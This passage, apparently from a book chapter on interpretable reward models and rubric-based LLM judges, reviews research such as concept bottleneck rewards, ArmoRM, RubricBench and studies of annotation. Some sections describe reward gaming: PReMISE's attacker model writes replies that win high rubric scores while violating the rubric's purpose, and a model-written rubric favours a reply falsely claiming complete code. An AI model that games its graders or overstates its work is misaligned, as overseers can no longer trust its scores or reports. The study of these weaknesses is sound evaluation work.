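Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, applied the idea to chatbot replies. Their Concept Bottleneck Reward Model scores a reply on ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The reward is a weighted sum in which the weights depend on the prompt:

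r(x, y) = w₁(x) · c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x) · c₁₀(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, and each c is a concept score. One small network computes the concept scores and another computes the weights, both from a language model's internal representations. The Bradley-Terry model then converts the difference in reward between two replies into the chance of preferring one to the other.

When the weights depend on the prompt, the same difference in scores can favour either reply. Suppose reply A is one point more correct than reply B and one point less readable. For a question about a child's medicine, correctness might have a weight of 2 and readability 0.5, so A leads by 1.5 points and has an 82% chance of being preferred. For a request for a bedtime story, the weights might be reversed, and A's chance would be 18%.

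The model predicts a mean and a variance for each concept score. If reply A's correctness has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.3, and reply B's has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.2, the difference has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.5. The variance of the difference measures the model's uncertainty about which reply is more correct.

Each concept label records which of the two replies does better on that concept. The labels are therefore rankings too, but on one quality at a time, like the questions Peng and colleagues asked about the colour and size of mushrooms. Training gives equal weight to the preference loss and the concept loss, which also worked best for the mushrooms.

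### Choosing the next label

Collecting ten labels for every pair would be expensive, so the model selects which labels to request. Each request is about one pair and one concept, such as "which of these two replies is more honest?" In each round, the model receives 320 labels and is retrained. Laguna and colleagues compared four rules for selecting the labels.

The simplest is to choose at random. The second picks the label for which the difference in concept scores has the largest variance. The third, which they call the concept-weighted influence score, also takes into account whether the concept matters to the reward. It fixes the concept at a set value, recomputes one reply's lead over the other, and adds a small bonus for uncertainty:

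influence score = |lead − lead with the concept fixed| + 0.1 × variance

Setting a concept to the same value in both replies changes one reply's lead over the other by the concept's weight times the difference between the replies' original values for that concept. The same product determines which feature a person is likely to name in Basu and colleagues' feature queries.

The fourth rule is expected information gain, which Bıyık and colleagues also used to choose questions for a robot's user. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, give it in the form

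gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Here p is the predicted probability of an answer under one plausible setting of the model's parameters, and H is the entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. Both averages run over all plausible settings. The gain is large when each setting gives a high probability to one answer, but that answer differs between settings.

Suppose the model as a whole gives even odds on a label about truthfulness, because half the settings give 95% and the other half give 5%. The gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, since either answer would rule out many of the settings. If every setting gave 50%, the gain would be zero, as it was for Bıyık and colleagues' identical clips. (Laguna and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, which would make every gain zero or negative. Houlsby's order matches their description of the rule.)

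Information gain raised concept accuracy fastest, and the influence score came second. Choosing by variance made no clear difference, perhaps because a large variance can mean that two replies are hard to compare. Preference accuracy stayed about the same under all four rules.

### GPT-4o's opinion of GPT-4o's opinion

Laguna and colleagues took prompts and replies from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 prompts with four machine-written replies each, and had GPT-4o compare the replies on the ten concepts. One of their captions calls the results "human-annotated concept scores from an LLM judge", but no person labelled anything for this experiment. We therefore can't learn from it how reliably people would answer such questions, how long they would take, or whether choosing questions by information gain would select ones that people find hard.

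The researchers computed the preference labels as a linear combination of the same ten GPT-4o scores, so these labels didn't come from people either. This guarantees that the concept list is complete and that a weighted sum is the right way to combine the scores, whereas people's verdicts often depend on more than the facts they label. The paper doesn't mention varying the combination from prompt to prompt, so the experiment probably didn't test the prompt-dependent weights.

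Surprisingly, then, better concepts didn't lead to better predictions of preference. Laguna and colleagues suggest that noisy or biased feedback made preference accuracy unstable, but these preference labels came from a formula. Overlap between the concepts seems a likelier explanation. A more correct reply is usually also more truthful and more helpful, so a model can predict the total well without distinguishing the concepts. If so, the extra concept labels made the reward easier to inspect but no more accurate.

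The advantage also disappeared when the researchers used representations from Llama-3-8B instead of Llama-2 7B. They suspect Llama-3 had seen UltraFeedback during training. A stronger model might also have already represented these concepts well, leaving less to gain from labelling them.

### Nineteen ratings and a gate

A year earlier, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had introduced a similar reward model, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, honesty and code readability, drawn from eight datasets. These are absolute ratings of single replies, so they record how strongly one reply is preferred to another, which a plain choice does not.

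A second network, called a gate, turns the prompt into 19 weights that are never negative and add up to one. Because most of the ratings rose with verbosity, the researchers first subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each, chosen so that the result had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. They then trained the gate on ordinary preferences. The final reward is

R = Σ gᵢ(x) · (rᵢ − λᵢ · r(verbosity))

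where gᵢ is the weight that the gate gives to rating rᵢ, and λᵢ is the size of the correction. After Lamparth and colleagues' experience with length penalties, we might wonder whether another bias took the place of verbosity.

On RewardBench, a test of how often reward models pick the better of two replies, ArmoRM scored 89.0 in 2024. The Bradley-Terry model it was built on scored 83.6, and a model about 40 times larger scored 89.3. Most of the improvement came from difficult chat and reasoning questions, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. ArmoRM was also trained on additional data, so the named ratings may not explain all of the improvement.

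Laguna and colleagues object that some of ArmoRM's concepts repeat one another, that different datasets supply different labels, and that its language model had already been trained on the same preference data. They add that nobody checked how accurate the individual concepts were, and that the method assumes every concept label is available.

ArmoRM's appendix supports the first two objections. Helpfulness appears twice, rated once by 200 people in the United States and once by GPT-4. The researchers kept the two ratings separate because the raters followed different instructions. Each reply has only some of the 19 ratings, so a difference between two concepts may partly come from differences between datasets or raters. The objection about missing labels is weaker, since training skips the ratings that a reply lacks.

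Laguna and colleagues avoid the uneven labelling by having GPT-4o label everything, but their list of concepts still includes both correctness and truthfulness. They also lose the human ratings that ArmoRM had for some of its concepts. Neither paper shows that its named scores match what people mean by the names.

Named scores also explain only the last step of the model's computation. *reward-lens* (2026) traced how the difference in reward between two replies builds up through a network's layers. In an ordinary single-score reward model, half of the final difference had appeared about 90% of the way through the layers, whatever quality the replies differed in. In ArmoRM, that point came earlier on average but varied much more from pair to pair. An engineer can read ArmoRM's 19 ratings and their weights, but still has to investigate how the network produced each rating.

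Some later systems use written rules where these models use concept names. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) lists Laguna and colleagues' model among its closest predecessors, along with a method that labels each pair of replies using the safety rules on which the two replies differ most. The paper's own system uses a set of rules that software can check for consistency, and stores the steps from the rules to each preference label.

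## Defining a concept in words

A concept bottleneck learns each concept from labelled cases. With a capable language model, a person can instead describe the concept in a sentence and use the model to classify cases. This takes far fewer labels, but the description has to be worded well and the model has to apply it as the person intended.

### From criteria to a score

The person writes a list of criteria and usually gives each one a weight. A language model, called the judge, reads a case and answers yes or no to each criterion. A program then adds up the weights of the criteria that the case meets, and often divides by the highest possible total:

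score(x) = Σ wᵢ · yᵢ(x) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here yᵢ(x) is 1 if the judge finds that case x meets criterion i, and 0 otherwise. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight. The formula is another weighted sum of features, but here the writer chooses the weights.

Suppose a doctor writes four criteria for replies to the man with a cold, and a judge applies them to three replies.

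| Criterion | Weight | Guideline reply | Guideline reply with explanation | Antibiotic reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends rest and fluids | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains why antibiotics won't help | 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Tells the patient when to see a doctor | 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Recommends a drug that doesn't treat the illness | −5 | No | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | 3/10 = 0.3 | 7/10 = 0.7 | (3 − 5)/10 = −0.2 |

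The explained reply scores highest and the antibiotic reply lowest. Engineers can use such scores to compare chatbots, pick the best of several replies, or reward a model during training.

If the doctor had forgotten the fourth criterion, the guideline reply and the antibiotic reply would have tied at 0.3. They would also have tied if the doctor had included that criterion but the judge hadn't noticed that the drug was useless. A reader needs to see the table, not only the scores, to tell these two mistakes apart.

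Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, was an early form of this approach. Researchers wrote a short list of principles, and a language model used them to criticise and revise its own replies, then to choose the less harmful of two replies. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices instead of on human labels for harmfulness. The method drew one principle at random for each comparison, so the principles had no weights.

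Anthropic's principles applied to every conversation, while the doctor's criteria apply to one question. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) studies reusable criteria and points out that a flaw in one can spread through a whole benchmark or training run. In one of its examples, the criterion is that a reply should be "helpful, factual, and clear". A shop accepts returned electronics for 30 days, but a fluent reply to a customer's question about returns invents a 60-day limit. A judge given only that criterion may give the reply a high score.

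### Experts writing in advance

For specialist subjects, researchers usually ask experts to write the criteria before anyone sees the replies. Physicians wrote and weighted the criteria in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, and other researchers now use those criteria as a standard. *Rubricon* (2026), which generates rubrics automatically, scores the same replies with its own rubrics and the physicians', then checks how closely the two rankings match.

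In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently read each instruction and wrote two to ten yes/no criteria for a good reply. They couldn't see the replies, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to a favourite. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping what both annotators agreed on and removing anything subjective or ambiguous. Most final rubrics had four to six criteria.

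Annotators also had to write down requirements that the instruction only implied. A walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if nobody asks for them, and an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon. An expert adds these requirements to the ones a judge could copy from the instruction.

The reviewer's rule has a drawback, since a criterion that only one annotator thought of may be the one that matters. It also depends on people sharing a standard. When people legitimately want different things, each needs a separate definition, and most have never written one.

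### Interviews by a language model

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people on three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. In some interviews GPT-4 asked open questions, such as which hobbies the person enjoyed and why. In others it asked yes/no questions, or invented cases for the person to judge. After five minutes, GPT-4 read the transcript and predicted the person's verdicts on new cases. The researchers recorded the probability GPT-4 gave to each answer the person chose.

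Of the 388 participants, 86 wrote a description of their preferences without an interview. Interviews gave better predictions than these descriptions in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten on a measure that also rewarded learning quickly. Yes/no questions beat written descriptions on all three topics, although the moral topic had too few participants to establish a difference.

The study compared interviews with example labels only for the article topic. In that comparison, 61 people spent the five minutes labelling real news articles, which the researchers picked either at random or for variety. The interviews predicted people's choices significantly better than the labels did, especially when the questions were open. An answer about a hobby can cover hundreds of articles, not just the one that a label covers directly.

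The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to labels. The labelled articles came from a Microsoft news collection, but the researchers gathered the test articles separately from popular newspapers and magazines. Labels on articles more like the test ones might have been more useful. Five minutes is also a short time. Given longer, labels would presumably catch up, because people can keep labelling long after they run out of things to say about their interests.

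Participants generally found interviews less mentally demanding than writing a description, particularly when they only had to answer yes-or-no questions or judge examples. Li and colleagues report that interviews also took less effort than labelling. They found no sign that talking to GPT-4 had changed people's verdicts, which matters because a leading question could make someone easier to predict by changing their mind.

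People who wrote their own descriptions tended to overrate them. When asked how well they had covered their preferences about articles, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave a rating of 5.3 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For the moral topic, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted an address ending in ".edu". For email addresses, GPT-4 made slightly worse predictions with the written descriptions than with no information about the person, although this difference could be due to chance.

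### Describing a rater's values

A language model can also write the definition from judgments a person has already made. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro some of a person's ratings and asked it to list the values and beliefs that might explain them. They call this list a value profile. One profile of a person who rated conversations for toxicity includes "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior" and "Focus on intent rather than impact". A second model, trained for this task, predicted the person's other ratings from the profile.

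To find out how much a person's written profile left out, the researchers also trained versions of the second model that were given some of the person's ratings instead of the profile. The table shows the share of new ratings that each version predicted correctly.

| Task | Nothing about the person | Value profile | 4 ratings | 8 ratings | Most ratings tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey in the US | 52.0% | 60.3% | 58.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% (up to 32) |
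| Hate speech | 70.5% | 74.8% | 74.1% | 75.5% | 76.3% (up to 32) |
| Toxic conversations | 71.8% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 76.3% | 77.0% (up to 16) |

A profile was therefore worth roughly four to eight ratings. Sorensen and colleagues also measured the information in each description by how much it reduced the average loss on new ratings. For the opinion survey, the loss was 0.987 with no information about the person, 0.870 with a profile and 0.829 with the most ratings. The profile kept (0.987 − 0.870) / (0.987 − 0.829) = 74% of the usable information in the ratings. The figure was above 70% on all four large datasets.

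That comparison may favor the profiles. According to the paper, Gemini could use every rating set aside for writing a profile, but the profiles were compared with only 16 or 32 ratings. Each person in the toxicity data had given about 400 ratings, so in many cases the profile probably drew on far more ratings than the 16 it was compared with.

The profiles required no extra effort from the raters, but only because they had already rated the examples. Nobody in the study wrote a profile, corrected one or said whether it was accurate, and Sorensen and colleagues leave that question to future work. The quality of the model that wrote the profiles also mattered. On the toxicity data, predictions were worse with profiles from two smaller models than with no profile.

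These results are consistent with those from the interviews, even though words did better than labels in one study and worse in the other. An interviewer can ask about things the labels don't cover, but a profile only summarises the ratings it came from, so it can't contain more information about the person than they do.

An advantage of profiles is that people can read and change them. For the case "Choosing not to get a vaccine", the model predicted a 94% chance of "immoral" from a profile that put the collective good first, and a 92% chance of "moral" from one that emphasised individual liberty. The researchers then picked pairs of profiles with very different predictions and asked Gemini to match each profile to its prediction. It was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. A person who edits their profile could therefore often foresee the effect, at least for large changes.

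### Criteria that models leave out

Many systems have the judge, instead of experts, write a rubric for each instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested how well this works on 1,147 pairs of replies covering general chat, coding, science, safety and instruction following. They selected pairs in which the worse reply looks better, for example because it is at least 1.5 times as long, or in which the reasoning contains hidden errors. Each judge chose the better reply with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with a rubric written by humans.

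| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. The judge was the same in each comparison, so the difference comes from the criteria. It would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the pairs in this test were chosen to mislead. Much stronger models released since the test may also write better rubrics.

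The judge, Gemini-3-Flash, scored about 57% no matter how many rubrics it sampled, but it scored 75.4% when given just two criteria from the human rubric and 85.3% when given eight.

In one example, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries to another format and handles "all the cases", which isn't feasible. The human rubric requires a reply to admit this and to state which cases it covers. The model's rubric requires particular libraries and treats "all the cases" as a condition to meet, so it favours a reply that falsely claims to be complete over one that admits it covers only some cases. In another, a user asks what 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewards correct arithmetic with a made-up rate.

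This problem was clearest on safety questions. As the judge, Gemini-3-Flash was between 25% and 29% accurate with model-written rubrics and about 90% accurate with human-written ones. The model-written rubrics did not require refusal, so the judge usually preferred the wrong reply.

Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, but some could be sensible criteria that the annotators missed or that the reviewer removed.

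### Rubrics for moral dilemmas

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked language models to write rubrics for moral dilemmas from MoReBench, a collection for which professional philosophers had written rubrics of weighted criteria. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, rubrics by three leading models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics. When the same models discussed the dilemmas instead, their answers met only 68% to 72% of the philosophers' criteria, so writing a rubric brought out considerations that the models had left out of their answers.

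These figures are far higher than the 26% to 54% in *RubricBench*, partly because the two tests count matches differently. Zhang and colleagues looked for a matching criterion, while Zhu and Lazar asked a model whether the rubric as a whole expressed the philosopher's moral point. Zhu and Lazar also did not select their dilemmas to mislead. Their measure may be rather lenient, since Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, scored 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6%.

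Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar also counted more criteria that appeared only in a model's rubric (5,748) than only in a philosopher's (2,542). Many of the models' extra criteria were about how to reason well, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. On consequences and harm, the counts were almost even (878 for the models and 917 for the philosophers). The models' rubrics therefore added fewer new moral considerations than the totals suggest, though they covered deception and dignity more often than the philosophers' did.

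Small differences in wording had a large effect on whether an answer met a criterion. Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs in which a philosopher's criterion and a model's made much the same point, and checked the same answer against both criteria in each pair. Answers met the model's version 89.4% of the time and the philosopher's 81.4%. The philosophers often added a qualification such as "honestly", or put two requirements into one criterion, which gave an answer more ways to fail.

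Zhu and Lazar then had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44% of criteria that were too specific by MoReBench's own standard. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, although their answers were unchanged. They conclude that the original rubrics had made the models look worse at moral reasoning than they are.

Another reading is that more general criteria are easier to satisfy. Under the rewritten rubric, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either the two reason about morality almost equally well or the new rubric doesn't measure the difference. To decide, researchers would need to check which version of the rubric better matches people's verdicts on the answers.

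### One rule or fifty-seven

Even a complete rubric helps only if the judge applies it correctly. With the human rubrics in *RubricBench*, the best judge still chose the worse reply about 15% of the time. In one case, the rubric required complete code that the user could paste in. The judge noted that one reply failed this requirement, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

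The other rules on the list can also affect how a judge applies a rule. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, took 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Six judges read 500 conversations and decided whether the chatbot had broken each rule, once with the whole list in view and once with a single rule at a time.

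For each judge, showing the whole list of rules instead of a single rule significantly changed the results for between 65% and 79% of the rules, and the judge almost always found fewer violations with the whole list. In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when shown only the rule against giving regulated advice, but when shown all the rules it replied, "I don't see major violations."

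Many of the biggest changes involved rules of style, such as being warm or concise, but some involved much more serious rules, including staying within the agreed limits of a task and trying to prevent imminent harm. A company might intend such a rule to be absolute and not realise that the judge has been weighing it against the others.

Liao and colleagues also asked judges whether a conversation broke any rule on a list. A consistent judge should say yes exactly when it finds at least one violation while checking the rules separately. With two rules, the judges' overall and separate verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, and with all 57 rules, in 40% to 80%. When judges had to answer for every rule before giving the overall verdict, that verdict almost always matched their answers, so the conflicts came from how they read the individual rules.

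Part of the increase may come from errors accumulating across the 57 rules. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time when it sees one rule alone, and the errors are independent, it will report at least one violation in 68% of harmless conversations (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). The separate verdicts could therefore be too strict, rather than the joint ones too lenient. Lawyers also read a rule in light of the rules around it, and "be concise" means something different next to "be thorough". The study measures consistency and has no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so it can't show which are right.

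This makes the judging procedure part of a rubric's definition. A judge that sees each rule separately tends to be stricter, but it needs more calls, 57 per conversation for a rubric of 57 rules. Telling judges to go through the rules one by one reduced contradictions for three models and increased them for two. Training one judge to match the verdicts it gave when it saw each rule separately cut its contradiction rate from 71% to 38%.

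### Agreement and loopholes

Engineers often test a rubric by checking whether different judges give the same scores, but Roy and colleagues show that this can miss serious weaknesses. They tested several sets of reusable criteria, most of which earlier methods had inferred from people's preferences. For each criterion, one language model wrote 500 replies intended to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. A second model, acting as judge, scored the replies from 0 to 10, and a third, which couldn't see the scores, decided whether each high-scoring reply was a cheat. The "fool rate" is the share of all attempts that scored at least 7 and were cheats.

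Judges, like annotators, can agree on a misreading. Two of the rubrics had nearly the same agreement between judges (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 and 0.58), but their fool rates were 52% and 33%. The rubric with the lowest agreement, 0.32, also had the lowest fool rate, 30%.

The absolute rates are uncertain because models filled all three roles. People who checked the third model's decisions agreed with about 73% of the cheats it identified. A more skilful attacker might also find loopholes this one missed.

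Precise criteria, like vague ones, can be easy to exploit. Roy and colleagues' rubric had a fool rate of 46%, which they attribute partly to its specific criteria giving the attacker a clear target. In the doctor's rubric, a reply could earn three points for "tells the patient when to see a doctor" by advising the patient to go if they turn blue, but a patient with pneumonia who followed that advice might wait far too long.

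### Revising the words

A written criterion is easy to repair once someone finds the loophole. The doctor could add that the advice must mention a fever lasting more than three days, and the new version would apply to every reply from then on. A reward model trained on rankings has no such sentence to change. Roy and colleagues had a model make such repairs to written criteria, including splitting a criterion in two, limiting the score when a key condition fails, and replacing an abstract word with something a judge can observe. The fool rate fell from 46% to 36%, and agreement barely changed (from 0.53 to 0.52).

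Liao and colleagues also revised their list of rules, using a system that looked for ambiguous conversations and rewrote the rules to resolve the ambiguity. The two best versions stated which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. They resolved the contradiction in 18% and 21% of new conversations, respectively, and created a contradiction in 4%. The researchers advise having people check any revision, since it can make a rule clearer by changing its meaning.

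Reading a revised rubric isn't enough to tell whether it has improved. Roy and colleagues' repairs made their rubric harder to cheat, but its accuracy in predicting people's preferences stayed at about 65%. Accuracy rose, to 68.6%, only after they limited the rubric to criteria on which people's preferred replies tended to score higher. They needed verdicts on whole replies to identify those criteria. Some of the criteria they dropped, such as brevity, were clear but favoured the preferred reply only about half the time.

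Some of what people want, such as the qualities of a good goldfish poem, may also be hard to put into words, and Zhang and colleagues accept that yes/no criteria may not suit creative writing. In other cases, people could state a criterion but don't think of it until they see an example. The participant who accepted the ".edu" address, for instance, could easily have added it to the list. The borderline pictures in *Agile Deliberation* help people think of such criteria, so its written definitions come partly from labeled examples.

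When a definition and a verdict conflict, which one should change depends on the concept. For a taste in articles, the person's reaction to an actual article is probably the better guide. But a rule against dangerous medical advice may exist precisely because people like some of the replies it forbids. Roy and colleagues exclude such rules from their method, which treats people's preferences as the standard a rubric should match.

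## When concept answers do not add up to the verdict

Rubrics and concept bottlenecks both use a formula to compute the verdict from answers about single concepts. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether the computed verdict matches the one people give directly. Their formula, which counts an item as breaking the rule if it has any of three features, is so simple that it could hardly be wrong.

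### Four invented rules

The researchers wrote a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for an online forum. For each rule, they selected 2,000 photos or comments in which at least one of the features could arguably be present.

| Setting | An item breaks the rule if it... | Extra violations when computed from features |
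|---|---|---|
| Clothing | shows a lot of skin, has text or pictures on it, or includes short shorts or a short skirt | under 8 points |
| Meals | is high in sugar, contains a lot of fried food, or has less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Pets | is large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments | is negative about race, religion or another sensitive characteristic, is threatening, or is obscene | under 8 points |

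One group of crowdworkers said whether each of the three features was present in an item. They never saw the rule, and the researchers counted a violation whenever a worker marked at least one feature. Another group read the rule, said whether an item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people in each group judged every item, and nobody judged the same setting in both groups. Logically, the two procedures should give the same result.

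For a typical item, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the groups by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and pets. These averages ignore the direction of each difference, so random variation inflates them. On an item that divides people evenly, two groups of 20 would differ by about 13 points on average even if both answered the same question. The figures in the table take direction into account, so they are a better guide. In all four settings, the feature questions produced more violations than the rule question.

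Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately. The groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, with the other two settings in between. Up to 5% of items would differ significantly by chance, so the evidence of a gap for comments comes from the average over all 2,000 of them. Differences were more common on disputed items, where at least 20% of the feature group's verdicts disagreed. The groups differed significantly on 63% of the disputed meals.

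To test whether missing context explained the difference, a third group learned the setting before answering the feature questions, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. "High skin exposure" might mean one thing at a party and another at work. The third group's answers still differed significantly from the rule group's in all four settings. For meals and pets, the context made no significant difference to the feature answers. For comments, it raised the share of items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%.

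### Three chances to say yes

Accumulated mistakes could explain the gap. If people wrongly and independently mark each absent feature 5% of the time, an item with none of the three features gets at least one mark 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). A single question about the rule, with the same error rate, would wrongly flag the item only 5% of the time. The resulting nine-point gap on harmless items is larger than the gap for clothing or comments. To produce a gap of 15 to 20 points, people would have to mark absent features about 9% to 12% of the time, which is not absurd for crowdworkers deciding from a photo whether a meal is high in sugar. Mistakes may also accumulate for judges that check 57 rules one at a time.

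The rule group marked 11 of the 12 features less often than the other group did. Mistakes that accumulate across three questions can't be the whole explanation, because they wouldn't make the groups differ on any single feature.

The sceptic can reply that the missing ticks may result from the verdict rather than cause it. The rule group marked features as reasons for a verdict, so someone who had just decided that a meal was acceptable would look inconsistent if they then ticked "high sugar". Balagopalan and colleagues tested the order of the questions on part of their data and found that people gave much the same verdicts whether they assessed the features before or after. But those people still knew that they were judging a violation, and may have adjusted their feature answers to fit. A cleaner test would show people the rule and ask only about the features. Until someone runs it, the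 most likely explanation is that accumulated mistakes account for part of the gap and that people also judge the features more leniently when a rule depends on them.

### The benefit of the doubt

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people are lenient because wrongly ruling that a dog can't live in the building may hurt its owner, while wrongly calling the dog large does no harm. People may therefore want to be surer before they report a violation than before they mark a feature.

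If a false accusation is c times as bad as a missed violation, a person who wants to minimise expected harm should report a violation only when its probability is above c / (1 + c). This threshold is 50% when both mistakes are equally bad and 75% when a false accusation is three times as bad. In the second case, someone who is 60% sure that a spaniel counts as large would tick "large" on the feature form but let the spaniel stay under the rule. Their belief about the dog is the same both times, but only the ruling depends on how bad each mistake would be.

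If this explanation is right, engineers could keep the feature questions, ask people how sure they are, and apply a stricter threshold when computing the verdict. They would still need some direct verdicts to determine how strict the threshold should be.

The gap also appears in models trained on these answers. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each group's answers and tested them on new items, treating the rule group's verdicts as correct. Classifiers trained on the feature group's answers were less accurate and reported more false violations. Using these answers reduced accuracy about as much as adding random errors to 20% to 40% of the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to a larger language model improved accuracy by 2.1%, while training the small model on direct verdicts improved it by 5.5%. The results for comments varied a lot between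 training runs, however.

These comparisons favour direct verdicts by design, since a model trained on direct verdicts is tested on the same kind of answer. The lost accuracy matters only if the direct verdict should be the standard.

### Which answer should stand?

The argument for the direct verdict is simplest when the aim is to automate decisions that people already make. If most people would let the spaniel stay, a machine that evicts it has failed to copy them. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that juries usually don't report their factual findings before their verdict, and that US Supreme Court justices vote on a case before one of them writes the reasons. They see no obvious mistake in this for automation to correct.

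On the other hand, any one of the features is enough under the rule. A meal that is high in sugar breaks the policy even if the person checking it would rather let it pass. Written features at least show everyone what is supposed to count, while unwritten leniency is hard to inspect and may be unfair. For example, people might give the benefit of the doubt to a poodle more readily than to a pit bull of the same size.

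Balagopalan and colleagues accept that human verdicts can be biased but doubt that sticking to facts removes the bias. Their example is COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It learned from factual records of who was arrested again, but those records reflect any bias in whom the police arrest. They recommend collecting verdicts under conditions designed to reduce bias, which costs more than reusing existing labels.

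To help settle the matter, the people who wrote the pet rule could look at the dogs for which the two procedures give different results. If they agree with the lenient verdicts, they can change "large" to "clearly large", which should bring new feature answers closer to the verdicts. If they think those dogs should go, the direct verdicts are wrong by the rule's standard, and a model should not learn from them.

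### Whose idea of hateful?

This remedy assumes that there is one rule and somebody has the authority to interpret it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that anyone collecting labels should decide in advance whether to invite the annotators' own beliefs or impose a single definition. To show how much this choice matters, they had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

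| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The figures for the first group imply that people answering at random with the same proportion of yes and no would agree about 67% of the time. The group agreed 73.9% of the time, which is only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement ((0.739 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674) = 0.20).

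People who received the short definition agreed no better than those who gave their personal opinion, and there was no systematic difference in which posts divided the two groups. Presumably the people given the definition read it and kept using their own idea of hate speech. Researchers who ask whether a concept applies may therefore collect personal verdicts without realising it, particularly for value-relevant concepts.

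Detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement by telling people how to decide the disputed cases. A platform enforcing its own policy needs this consistency, though it doesn't prove that the guidelines classify the right things as hateful. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful would learn more from the first group, whose low agreement may reflect real differences of opinion. It may also reflect carelessness, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart when there is no correct answer.

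Balagopalan and colleagues class all of these questions as factual because none of them asks whether a post violates a content policy. The distinction is not sharp, since a question about "the criteria for hate speech" sounds a lot like a question about a rule. This suggests a further experiment in which the pet rule defines "large" as over 20 kilograms and gives every dog's weight. There would then be few close calls to treat leniently, and the gap might shrink. Balagopalan and colleagues themselves call for experiments that vary how subjective the features are.

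### Two models of the same person

In both experiments, different people answered different questions. In *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), each person instead built a model of their own views in two ways and chose between the results. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend who should receive each donation. Its staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations took part.

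Each person first answered 40 to 50 comparisons between two possible recipients. The recipients differed in features such as travel time, the poverty rate in the area, the number of people served and the time since the last donation. The researchers fitted a first model, a weighted sum of the features, to these answers. In a second session, the person wrote down how many points each feature should contribute, tried the scores on a few comparisons and adjusted them. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the first model.

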